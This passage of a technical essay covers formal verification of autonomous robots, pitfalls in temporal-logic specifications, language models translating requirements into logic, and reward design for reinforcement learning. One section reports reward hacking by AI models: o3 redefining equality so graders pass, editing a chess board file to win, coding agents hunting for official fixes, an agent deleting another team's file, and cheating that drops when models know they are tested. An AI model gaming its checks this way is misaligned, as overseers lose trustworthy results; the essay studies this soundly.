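The proofs apply to the Dafny model, not to the Python program on the robot. The program calls library functions that Dafny lacks, so Farrell and colleagues wrote simplified versions. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds. Fully verifying even one of these functions is hard. The 2022 VerifyThis contest used the step that thins out the point cloud as a verification challenge. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, the best teams completed two of the five tasks, and nobody proved that the output was a correct thinned version of the input.

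Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One required the camera to stay at least half a metre from the target, so the researchers placed the camera at that distance by hand. Another concerned the arm's path, which they checked by watching it. The third required the target to be motionless before contact, so they gave it no initial velocity. In orbit, the service vehicle would first have to match the target's rotation, and Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to tell whether the target is motionless.

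### From simulation to hardware

In simulation, a 500 kg service vehicle caught a 9 kg rocket stage and met all the requirements. The physical testbed used two industrial arms, one carrying the gripper and the other moving the target as if it were weightless. On this testbed, Farrell and colleagues found that two monitors reported violations.

The hardware could not always reach the required grip of 180 newtons, which is the gripper's maximum force. It also failed R1.9, which says that the arm must pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, because the arm's safety mode stopped it before it reached 0.3. The researchers changed the requirements rather than the robot, to a force of 100 to 180 newtons and a distance of 0.2 to 0.5 metres. With these values, the testbed met the requirements too.

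Loosening a requirement until the system passes is risky, and the new numbers are acceptable only if a robot that meets them can still hold on to the debris. The original numbers, though, were partly guesses. Farrell and colleagues say the system was too new for them to set detailed requirements without an implementation to examine. They determined the force range by experiment and took the distance from similar real cases.

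The unit of that distance is unclear. The list of requirements gives metres, but the discussion of the testbed gives centimetres. A log entry contains only the number 0.301, which a monitor would accept in either unit.

To test the monitors, the researchers injected a fault by reducing the grip force to 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the fingers during the pull, and the force and distance monitors both reported a violation about 134 seconds after the grasp was first detected. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) refers to "injected faults", but the original paper describes only this one. The fault violated a requirement that already had a monitor, so the test provides little evidence about faults that nobody had anticipated. The monitors also read log files after each run, so they could not have warned the robot or blocked its movement.

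### Patterns, and a formula that is easy to get wrong

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 181 papers on verifying robots and finds that temporal logic is the most common way of stating properties. But most engineers have little practice writing it, and requirements about the order of events are especially difficult.

Suppose the owner of the six-region robot wants it to visit C0, C2 and C5 in that order, over and over, without skipping or repeating any of them. A natural first attempt is

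GF(c0 ∧ F(c2 ∧ F c5))

This formula is true whenever the robot visits C0, C2 and C5 infinitely often, in any order, because F allows anything to happen between visits. A robot that always goes from C0 to C5 to C2 therefore satisfies it, even though the formula seems to require C0, then C2, then C5, again and again.

The owner might then add that the robot must not return to a region until it has visited the next one:

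G(c0 → X(¬c0 U c2)) ∧ G(c2 → X(¬c2 U c5)) ∧ G(c5 → X(¬c5 U c0))

Without the X, a robot in C0 would have to be outside C0 or in C2 at that same moment, which is impossible. The owner also adds (¬c2 U c0) ∧ (¬c5 U c2) to set the order of visits in the first round.

The result is still wrong. The robot can go round once in the right direction, return to C0, and then go round in the opposite direction forever. Its visits are C0, C2, C5, C0, C5, C2, C0, C5, C2 and so on. Between any two visits to C0 it does visit C2, and the other two rules hold in the same way. A correct formula also has to keep the robot out of the region whose turn has not come:

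((¬c2 ∧ ¬c5) U c0) ∧ G(c0 → X((¬c0 ∧ ¬c5) U c2)) ∧ G(c2 → X((¬c2 ∧ ¬c0) U c5)) ∧ G(c5 → X((¬c5 ∧ ¬c2) U c0))

Since p U q requires q to happen eventually, this formula also keeps the robot patrolling forever. A model checker would not have revealed the earlier mistakes, because the reversing robot satisfies the formula the checker was given.

Specification patterns save engineers from deriving such formulas each time. A pattern is a formula with blanks to fill in for a common kind of requirement. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published the best-known catalogue in 1999, after collecting 555 specifications. Its patterns include absence (something never happens), response (one event always leads to another) and precedence (one event happens only after another). According to *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), the catalogue covered more than 90% of the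 specifications. FRETish borrows from this catalogue. A later catalogue for robot missions has 22 patterns for moving between places, avoiding them and reacting to events, including the strictly ordered patrol. The user still has to choose the right pattern, and an ordinary patrol and a strictly ordered one can sound much alike in English.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now translate the English sentences into formulas. To score them automatically, researchers compare the model's formula with an expert's. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them, and a program can check this. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), for example, uses Spot. The comparison only works if both formulas use the same names for the basic facts. When names may differ, some researchers ask another language model to judge, as in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications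 via LLMs* (2026).

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, judged the formulas by hand instead. They took 15 requirements, ranging from easy to very hard, from real software documents and had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate each one five times, which gave 450 formulas. They concluded that general-purpose models, without extra training for the task, are becoming useful for writing first drafts of formulas.

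In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as the correct formula became larger and its temporal operators more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence predicted success less consistently.

Mendoza and colleagues had the models write FRETish, or a similar structured language, instead of temporal logic. Their 218 requirements came from five collections, covering systems such as a medical ventilator, an autopilot and robots in the nuclear industry. Because English is ambiguous, experts listed every reasonable reading they could think of for many of the requirements, sometimes as many as 64 for one requirement. A model made ten attempts at each requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to an accepted reading. This method solved 1.57 times as many requirements as the best alternative with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and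 1.43 times as many with GPT-4.1.

Many errors still remained. On 101 requirements that an earlier tool could not break down into parts, Gemini succeeded 61% of the time and GPT-4.1 27%. Mendoza and colleagues then let Gemini produce up to 1,000 candidate formulas per requirement, but it found no acceptable formula for 14% of the requirements. These models and the ones Newcomb and Ochoa tested date from 2025, so current models probably make fewer mistakes.

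### Can a fluent translation hide a change of meaning?

The obvious objection to using language models is that a wrong formula can look as convincing as a right one. *LTLGuard* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It improves the output of small language models by forcing them to follow the grammar of LTL and showing them relevant examples. With one version of these aids, the share of Mistral-7B's formulas that were well formed rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%. Formulas that were well formed but wrong therefore rose from about 3% of the output to 54%. The model became much more useful, but its mistakes became harder to notice because a syntax check no longer caught most of them.

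People make the same kind of mistake, as the debris-grasping requirements show, so it matters in practice whether a reviewer can find it. Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to explain which part of the sentence corresponds to which part of the formula. This helps a reader follow the formula, but the same model writes the explanation and may describe what the formula was supposed to mean rather than what it does mean.

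Mendoza and colleagues show the reviewer traces instead. Their tool looks for a trace that some of the candidate formulas allow and others forbid, and the reviewer decides whether the system should be allowed to behave that way. Either answer eliminates some candidates. For R1.3.2, the tool could show a camera that delivers one full point cloud and then only empty ones. An engineer who rejects this trace rules out "eventually" without reading any logic.

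The tool picks traces that split the candidates as evenly as possible, so each answer removes about half of them. Nine candidates take about three questions. In the experiments, no requirement needed more than 11 traces, while an earlier method that compares candidates in pairs needed up to 93.

In this test, a program took the place of a human reviewer. It accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so its answers contained no errors from fatigue or misreading. Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so a correct one was always present. Without a correct candidate, the procedure would still return a formula, because every question leaves at least one candidate, but that formula would be wrong despite agreeing with all of the reviewer's answers.

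The tests also skip part of the translation, because Mendoza and colleagues gave the models a list of the basic facts to use so that the formulas would be comparable. The scores therefore mostly measure whether a model combines these facts correctly, not whether it would mistranslate "several grasps" as length(grasps) ≥ 0. Traces might not expose that mistake either. If every candidate contains the same wrong inequality, no trace can distinguish them on that point, so the reviewer is never asked about it.

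## Reward: a model-checked reward function for a simulated racing car

A reinforcement learning agent receives a numerical reward after each step, not the requirements themselves, so the designer has to translate the requirements into a reward function. Mistakes in this translation are as easy to miss as an "eventually" written in place of "always" in a requirement, and training makes them worse because the agent searches for whatever earns the most reward. Reward hacking means earning high reward without achieving what the designer intended.

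### The boat that never finished

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

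Such a reward function can look reasonable line by line, and the fault only appears when someone adds up the rewards of a whole run. Suppose a target earns 10 points and finishing earns 100, more than any single target. A boat that hits 15 targets and finishes after 100 seconds earns 250 points, but a boat that circles and hits three targets every ten seconds earns 300 in the same time.

DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving extra rewards on the way to a goal so that the agent learns faster. Extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. For potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a value φ(s), such as the boat's distance along the course, and pays

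γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for a step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over n steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted total is γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀). If the boat returns to its starting point, this equals (γⁿ − 1)φ(s₀), which is never positive as long as φ is never negative. Circling therefore earns nothing. However, this only stops the extra rewards from spoiling a correct reward for the task. It does not help if the reward for the task is itself wrong.

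### From goals to rewards in four steps

Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, in *MOVEMO*, tried to find mistakes in a reward function before training an agent on it. The paper, published in 2018, became chapter 3 of Mallozzi's thesis. Their method has four steps:

1. The designer models each goal as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, in the model checker Uppaal. Each state describes a situation of the agent, such as "centre of the road", and has its own formula for the reward. The rewards from all the automata are combined into one number.
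2. The designer writes properties that the rewards should have, and Uppaal checks them for every input in the model. If a property fails, Uppaal returns a counterexample and the designer corrects the reward function.
3. A program translates the automata into a monitor for Larva, a runtime verification tool. Clocks become timers, for example, and the conditions on transitions stay the same. During training, the monitor reads the simulator's signals and sends the agent its rewards.
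4. The same monitor records which states the agent visits.

In the third step, which Mallozzi and colleagues call enforcement, the monitor enforces only the reward function. The agent can still drive off the road, but it receives less reward if it does, whereas the monitors in a later chapter of the thesis block unsafe actions. The designer also writes the reward formulas by hand, while other methods, such as the one in *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), generate rewards from a formal specification.

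### A model of the driving goals

The test case was TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The agent controlled the steering, accelerator and brake, and had five goals:

| Goal | States | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle of the road | Centre, edge, off the road to the left or right | Depends on the distance from the middle, with an extra penalty for continuing to steer the wrong way |
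| Drive at 100 km/h, and slower before bends | Straight, curve | Depends on the difference from the target speed |
| Avoid damage | Normal, damage | Fixed penalty for each instance of damage |
| Avoid getting stuck | Stuck | Penalty for not moving forward, encouragement to steer hard |
| Avoid other cars | Several levels of distance on each of four sides | Penalty for being close |

Position and speed vary continuously, so Mallozzi and colleagues gave each signal a lower and an upper limit and divided the range into steps, which made the number of cases finite. The resulting model had 6 automata with a total of 21 states.

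It is unclear which goals this model included. Avoiding other cars takes four automata, and position, speed and damage take one each, which already makes seven. Mallozzi and colleagues list the model's signals as position, speed, angle and damage, so the verification may have left out the other cars.

The check also misses values between steps. If the speed rises in steps of 5 km/h, Uppaal checks the reward at 90 and 95 km/h but not at 92.3, which the simulator can produce. A formula with the wrong sign only between 91 and 94 km/h would pass. Mallozzi and colleagues do not give the step size or the limits of the ranges.

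### Two published properties

The paper prints two of the properties that Uppaal verified. Both begin with AG, which means "in every run, at every step". The first concerns speed on a straight road:

AG(Speed.goingStraight ∧ (goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10) ⇒ speedXreward < 0)

Here speedX is the car's current speed and goalSpeedStraight is the target of 100 km/h. The speed reward must therefore be negative whenever the car drives slower than 90 km/h on a straight.

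The English version requires a negative reward for any deviation of more than 10 km/h, which should include driving too fast. But at 150 km/h, the difference in the formula is 100 − 150 = −50. This is not greater than 10, so the formula allows any reward. A reward function that rewarded speeding would pass the check. Using the absolute value of the difference would fix this.

The second property concerns the combined reward. With most of the names shortened, it reads:

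AG(centre ∧ straight ∧ undamaged ∧ speederror < 10 ∧ goalSpeedStraight − speedX > 10 ⇒ total > 0)

In English, the property is that an undamaged car in the middle of the road, within 10 km/h of its target speed, should receive a positive overall reward. But the formula's condition restricts speed in two ways, and the paper never defines "speederror". If it means the target speed minus the current speed, or the absolute difference between them, "speederror" would have to be both below and above 10. The condition could then never arise, so the property would be vacuous, and Uppaal would confirm it for every reward function, including one that always punished the car.

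The two parts are compatible if speederror means the current speed minus the target. At 50 km/h, speederror would be −50, which is less than 10. But the property would then require a positive reward for a car that drives too slowly, and would not cover a car at the right speed.

This is most likely a misprint. The last part of the condition also appears in the first property, and without it the formula would match the English, provided speederror is the absolute difference. Uppaal may have checked a correct version, although the thesis repeats the formula unchanged three years later. The designer could test for this kind of mistake by using Uppaal to check whether any run reaches a state where the condition holds.

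### Faster learning, but more time stuck

Mallozzi and colleagues compared their reward function with an existing one for the same simulator:

R = V cos θ − V sin θ − V |TrackPos|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the road, and TrackPos is the car's distance from the middle of the road. The first term rewards speed along the road, the second is meant to penalize sideways movement, and the third penalizes distance from the middle.

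The printed formula has a mistake that model checking could catch. A car in the middle of the road at 100 km/h earns 100 for driving straight and 81 for pointing 10° to one side. If it points 10° to the other side, θ is negative, so the second term becomes a bonus and the car earns 116. The working program may well have used the absolute value of the second term. But if a designer had modelled the printed formula and required that no angle earn more than driving straight, Uppaal would have returned a counterexample.

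In each trial, the agent had to learn to drive and complete 20 laps. The results are averages over 100 trials:

| | Benchmark, no other cars | MoVEMo, no other cars | Benchmark, with other cars | MoVEMo, with other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| Time in mid-road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

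On an empty track, the agent with the MoVEMo reward needed 38% less time and about half as many episodes. With other cars, it needed only 8% less time and got stuck more often, even though the reward function penalised getting stuck. The penalties for being close to other cars may have encouraged it to hang back, but the experiment did not test this. Mallozzi and colleagues write that the reward for racing against others needs improvement. They do not report how much the trials varied, so the 8% could be due to chance.

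Verification does not by itself explain the faster learning, because two reward functions with the same formulas train the agent in the same way whether or not anyone has verified them. Verification could have helped only by leading the designers to correct mistakes. Mallozzi and colleagues report that it revealed mistakes, but they do not describe them or train an agent on the uncorrected version. The two reward functions they compared also differ in many other ways. For example, the benchmark rewards the car for going as fast as possible, while MoVEMo sets a target speed and adds separate penalties for damage and getting stuck. The richer reward is therefore the more likely cause, and Mallozzi and colleagues credit "more complex and robust reward functions".

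### A verified reward is not a verified driver

Uppaal proved properties of the reward's values, such as its sign when the car is too slow, but the car's driving was only measured. Proving that the trained car stays on the road would require analysing the neural network that chooses its actions together with the simulator's physics. Mallozzi acknowledges in the next chapter of the thesis that a trained agent may still act wrongly.

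Even a reward function with all the right signs can favour the wrong policy. None of the five goals, as the paper describes them, covers the direction of travel. A car driving the wrong way round the track, in the middle of the road at 100 km/h, would apparently earn full reward. Under the benchmark it would be penalised, because cos θ is negative when the car faces backwards. The reward in the MoVEMo program may also have used the angle, which was one of the modelled signals. In any case, the agent could not turn round and carry on, because the experiment ended an episode whenever the car stood at right angles to the road. That rule was part of the training set-up, not the verified reward.

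### Which reward hacks could such a check catch?

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes tests. Unlike the boat, these models can often identify their own behaviour as cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. After o3 planned one hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts even though the prompt described real-world consequences for scientific research. The models receive no reward in such tests, so METR treats the cheating as evidence of what they learned in training.

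METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection, where the model could see the whole scoring program.

Many of these hacks falsify the information that the scoring program receives. In one case, the program compared o3's answer with the correct one, and o3 redefined the "equals" operation so that the comparison always succeeded. A proof that the program gives full marks only for equal answers could have been sound, but it would have relied on the original definition of "equals". *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes the same problem in a Palisade Research experiment, where o3 played a chess engine it could not beat and hacked the game in 88% of its runs by editing the file that stored the board. The TORCS agent could only steer, accelerate and brake, so it could not alter its speed reading.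 An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to alter the inputs to its reward function, and checking the reward formula does not prevent this.

Other hacks produce a correct result in the wrong way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including Linux. Gui blocked internet access and removed later versions of the code, which might have contained the solutions. Nearly every model still searched for the solution, for example in the project's history or elsewhere on the disk. Such attempts were rare on easy problems. If a model copies the official fix, the tests pass just as they would if it had worked the fix out itself, so no property of a reward that depends only on the tests can distinguish the two cases.

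A check like MoVEMo's is more useful when the reward function omits a requirement that somebody can state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the safety company Gray Swan in which an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. If the reward measured only free space, the property "deleting a file in use never earns a positive reward" would fail. But the designer would have to think of the property, and the model would need a variable for whether a file is in use.

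Cheating rates in Gray Swan's 25-scenario test differ widely between models. Faisal gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

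These rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a different benchmark and found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt stated that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. These tentative results suggest that a low rate in a test may understate how often a model cheats elsewhere.

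Developers can also look for hacks in the agent's runs. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares several ways of detecting them in coding tasks and finds that a language model acting as judge works very well in clear cases, while extra hidden tests add little. METR warns against punishing the agent for each hack that a monitor detects, because the agent may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. It suggests correcting the scoring program instead. MoVEMo's designers likewise correct the reward when Uppaal returns a counterexample, but they can do so before any agent has trained on it.

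## Reward: deriving rewards from temporal logic goals

The designers of the racing-car reward wrote its formulas by hand and then checked them. Another approach is to write the goal in temporal logic and have a program derive the reward from it. This works only if the policy with the highest expected return is also the one most likely to achieve the goal.

### Giving the agent a memory

Take the goal "visit A, then B, and never touch a hazard":

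F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬h

Suppose the six-region robot starts in C1, A is C2, B is C0, and the hazard is the stairwell in C4. The shortest route goes right to A, back to C1 and left to B. In C1, the robot should go right before it has visited A and left afterwards. A policy that always makes the same move in C1 never reaches both A and B, so the robot has to remember whether it has visited A.

An automaton can provide this memory. It has a small number of states and moves between them according to the facts observed at each step:

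| State | Meaning | After A | After B | After the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Has not visited A | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ |
| q₁ | Has visited A but not yet B | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₂ | Has visited A and then B | q₂ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₃ | Has touched the hazard | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

A run achieves the goal if the automaton reaches q₂ and stays there.

Combining the robot's decision process with the automaton gives a product whose states are pairs, such as (C1, q₀). A move changes the region according to the robot's transition probabilities, and the new region changes the automaton's state according to the table. The product has 6 × 4 = 24 states, and the shortest route through it is (C1, q₀), (C2, q₁), (C1, q₁), (C0, q₂). Because (C1, q₀) and (C1, q₁) are different states, an ordinary policy can go right in one and left in the other.

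Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, add rewards to such automata. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a rule for updating the state from the observed facts, and a rule for the reward. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee to an office if it picked up the coffee first and broke no decorations on the way. A similar machine for the six-region robot gives a reward of 1 for the transition from q₁ to q₂ and 0 otherwise, and ends the run in q₂ or q₃. Ending the run slightly weakens the goal, because the robot only has to avoid the stairwell until it reaches B. If the run continued, this reward would give the robot no reason to stay out of the stairwell after reaching B.

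The machine detects events through a labelling function, which the designer also has to supply. If that function outputs "A" when the robot is only near A, the robot can earn the reward without visiting A.

### What rewards without memory cannot express

The usual reward function is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express some tasks. Suppose an agent visits two states, X and Y, and should use action 1 in one of them and action 2 in the other. Either assignment is allowed, so there are two acceptable policies. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Using action 1 in both states is then optimal too, although the task forbids it.

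*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it can be described by listing the allowed actions separately for each state. The "if" part is easy to prove, because a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. The task "always move in the same direction" fails the condition because the direction allowed in one state depends on the direction taken in others.

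Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It treats the rewards as unknowns in a set of linear inequalities, which require every acceptable policy to earn more than the policies that differ from it in one action. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no Markov reward.

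These results hold for a fixed set of agent states. A reward machine avoids the problem by adding states. For "always move in the same direction", the added states would record the first direction, and the machine would penalise any other.

### When the best return means the best chance

If the robot's reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, its expected return equals its probability of success, so the same policies maximise both. Discounting also rewards speed, and this can change which policy is best.

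Suppose the robot chooses between two speeds before it sets off. At full speed, it finishes on the third move but has a 5% chance of sliding into the stairwell first. At a crawl, it always succeeds, but only on the ninth move. The expected returns are 0.95γ² and γ⁸, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, these are 0.931 and 0.923, so the robot learns to take the risk. With γ = 0.995, they are 0.941 and 0.961, so it learns to crawl. Crawling is the better policy when γ is above about 0.9915. If the risk at full speed were 1%, this threshold would be about 0.9983, so a designer who does not know the risk cannot tell whether the discount factor is high enough.

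Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no single discounted reward works for the goal "eventually reach the target" under all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history of the run.

The proof compares two actions. Action 1 leads straight to the target, and action 2 leads to a waiting room. If nothing ever leaves the waiting room, the reward must give action 1 a higher return, by some margin. Because of discounting, everything after some step t contributes less than half that margin to the return. The proof then changes the probabilities so that the waiting room eventually leads to the target, but almost never within t steps, and action 1 very occasionally fails. Only action 2 is now certain to reach the target, but action 1 still has the higher return. A similar argument works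 for the goal "always stay safe".

Using the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted sum solves the problem for these two goals. For example, a machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot reaches the target. The average is then 1 for every run that reaches the target, however late, and 0 for every other run.

### Goals that never end

The patrol goal GF c5 requires the robot to visit C5 infinitely often, so no single event completes it. A Büchi automaton for such a goal marks some of its transitions as accepting. A run satisfies the goal if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

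The obvious reward, 1 for each accepting transition, can favour a policy that is less likely to achieve the goal. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that is equally likely to make one at every step or never make any. The second policy earns an average of 0.5 per step and the first only 0.1, although the first is certain to achieve the goal and the second has a 50% chance.

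Hahn and colleagues therefore add an artificial final state to the product and give a reward only for reaching it. Each accepting transition leads to this state with a small probability 1 − ζ. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions eventually reaches it, even if those transitions are rare. The certain policy now has an expected reward of 1 and the gamble 0.5, which are their probabilities of achieving the goal.

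The remaining error comes from runs that make a few accepting transitions and then get stuck where there are none. Such a run may reach the final state by chance before it gets stuck. This raises a policy's score by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its long-term behaviour. Maximising the reward therefore gives the right policy if (1 − ζ)f is smaller than the gap between the best policy's probability of success and the next best policy's. With f = 20 and a gap of 0.01, any ζ above 0.9995 is enough. If some policy succeeds with certainty, every ζ works in theory.

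In practice, ζ matters even then. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two chains of states. The wrong chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a dead end, while the correct chain has them only at the end, where they repeat forever. They trained agents for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. With a low ζ, Q-learning assigned the two chains equal values, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. With a high enough ζ, the policy chose the correct chain and always succeeded.

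The required ζ depends on f and the gap, both of which depend on the unknown transition probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a family of methods with this weakness. These methods give the right answer for the original goal only as their settings approach a limit that no actual setting reaches.

The type of automaton also matters, because no deterministic Büchi automaton can express "eventually stay in C5 forever", or FG c5. Hahn and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have two parts, the first without accepting transitions. The agent chooses when to jump to the second part, in effect guessing that the robot will stay in C5 from then on. In the second part, the observed facts determine the next state, and if the robot leaves C5, the run can no longer be accepted.

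An earlier method used Rabin automata, which can have several separate conditions for success, and rewarded the agent for meeting only one of them. Hahn and colleagues use a two-by-two grid to show how this can fail. The robot starts in one corner, must never enter the opposite corner, and must eventually settle in one of the other two cells. Each move takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. If it moves once and then stays put, it always succeeds. But if the reward covers settling in only one particular cell, a robot that lands in the other one keeps moving, and half the time its next move takes it into the forbidden corner. It then reaches the rewarded cell only two times in three. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses limit-deterministic automata because other types make learning difficult.

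Temporal logic goals can also be translated into average rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) considers a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Under any Markov reward, a car that visits once and then idles forever has the same long-run average as a car that idles from the start, so no Markov reward can distinguish them. A reward machine can distinguish them by tracking whether the car has visited never, once or more than once. The paper proves that a program can build a reward machine for every LTL goal, without knowing the transition probabilities, such that the policies that maximise average reward are the right ones for the goal. This settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also applies average rewards to tasks with no natural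 end.

### A thousand clean trials

Even with a correct reward, an agent may be unable to learn the right policy in a reasonable time. Suppose that each time a robot in a safe state takes a certain action, it has probability p of leaving that state for good. The engineer does not know whether p is 0 or 0.0001.

| | p = 0 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1,000 trials show no failure | 100% | 90.5% |
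| Probability of staying safe forever | 1 | 0 |
| Long-run average, with reward 1 per safe step | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted return, with reward 1 per safe step and γ = 0.99 | 100 | 99.02 |

The engineer should therefore expect a thousand trials without a failure in both cases. But if p is 0.0001, the robot is certain to leave the safe state eventually, because the probability of staying there for n steps, 0.9999ⁿ, shrinks to zero as n grows. Changing p from 0 to 0.0001, a difference too small to detect in a thousand trials, moves the probability of "always safe" from 1 to 0. The discounted return falls by only about 1%, because most of it comes from the first few hundred steps.

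Researchers usually ask that a learning algorithm be "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After a certain number of trials, the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety goals.

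At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a more general result in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. An LTL goal has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first steps of a run, up to some fixed number, always determine whether the run achieves the goal. "Safe for the next two steps" is finitary, but "always safe" and "eventually reach the target" are not.

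The proof uses two environments that look alike. In both, the agent can choose between two actions, and each usually leaves it where it is. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the target with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which action is right, and no method of guessing is right more than half the time in both environments. The chance of seeing no rare transition in N trials is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Half of this must be no more than δ, which gives

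N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the agent needs at least 23,025 trials when p = 0.0001 and 2.3 million when p = 0.000001. No number of trials that the designer fixes in advance is enough for every value of p.

To extend the proof to other goals, Yang and colleagues show that every goal that is not finitary has a loop where staying forever gives one verdict, but leaving after any number of rounds can give the opposite verdict. They then build the two environments around that loop, with a small unknown chance of leaving. They also ran several published algorithms on the two-action example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more trials to have a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy.

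Average rewards also have this problem, as the third row of the table shows. The 2024 algorithm for average rewards converges to an optimal policy only in the limit. After any finite number of trials, its user cannot tell how close the current policy is to optimal.

### Ways round the limit

The simplest reply is to choose a finite horizon. In the example, "safe for 1,000 steps" has probability 1 or 0.905, so a small change in p makes only a small difference. A robot also has a finite working life, so its owner rarely needs "always" literally. But the horizon can still be long. A robot that makes ten decisions per second makes 360,000 in a ten-hour shift, and with p = 0.0001 it is practically certain to fail during the shift. Keeping the risk per shift below 1% requires p to be below about 0.00000003. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes more than 100 million trials without a failure,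 or about four months of non-stop testing.

Another option is to change the logic. In a discounted temporal logic, later steps count for less, which makes learning easier. But Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, point out that its formulas mean something significantly different from undiscounted ones. If we rescale the discounted return in the example so that perfect safety scores 1, the robot that is certain to fail at some point still scores 0.99. Discounting makes the goal learnable because it gives the distant failure almost no weight. This is reasonable for a delivery robot that can be late, but not for a robot beside a stairwell.

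The third reply keeps the original goal but assumes more about the environment. Perez and colleagues give a PAC algorithm for all LTL goals if the user supplies a "recurrence time" T, roughly the number of steps after which a run has almost certainly settled into the behaviour it will repeat forever. The algorithm keeps a model of the environment and assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to certain success. The best policy in this model therefore keeps trying unfamiliar actions until the model's estimates are accurate.

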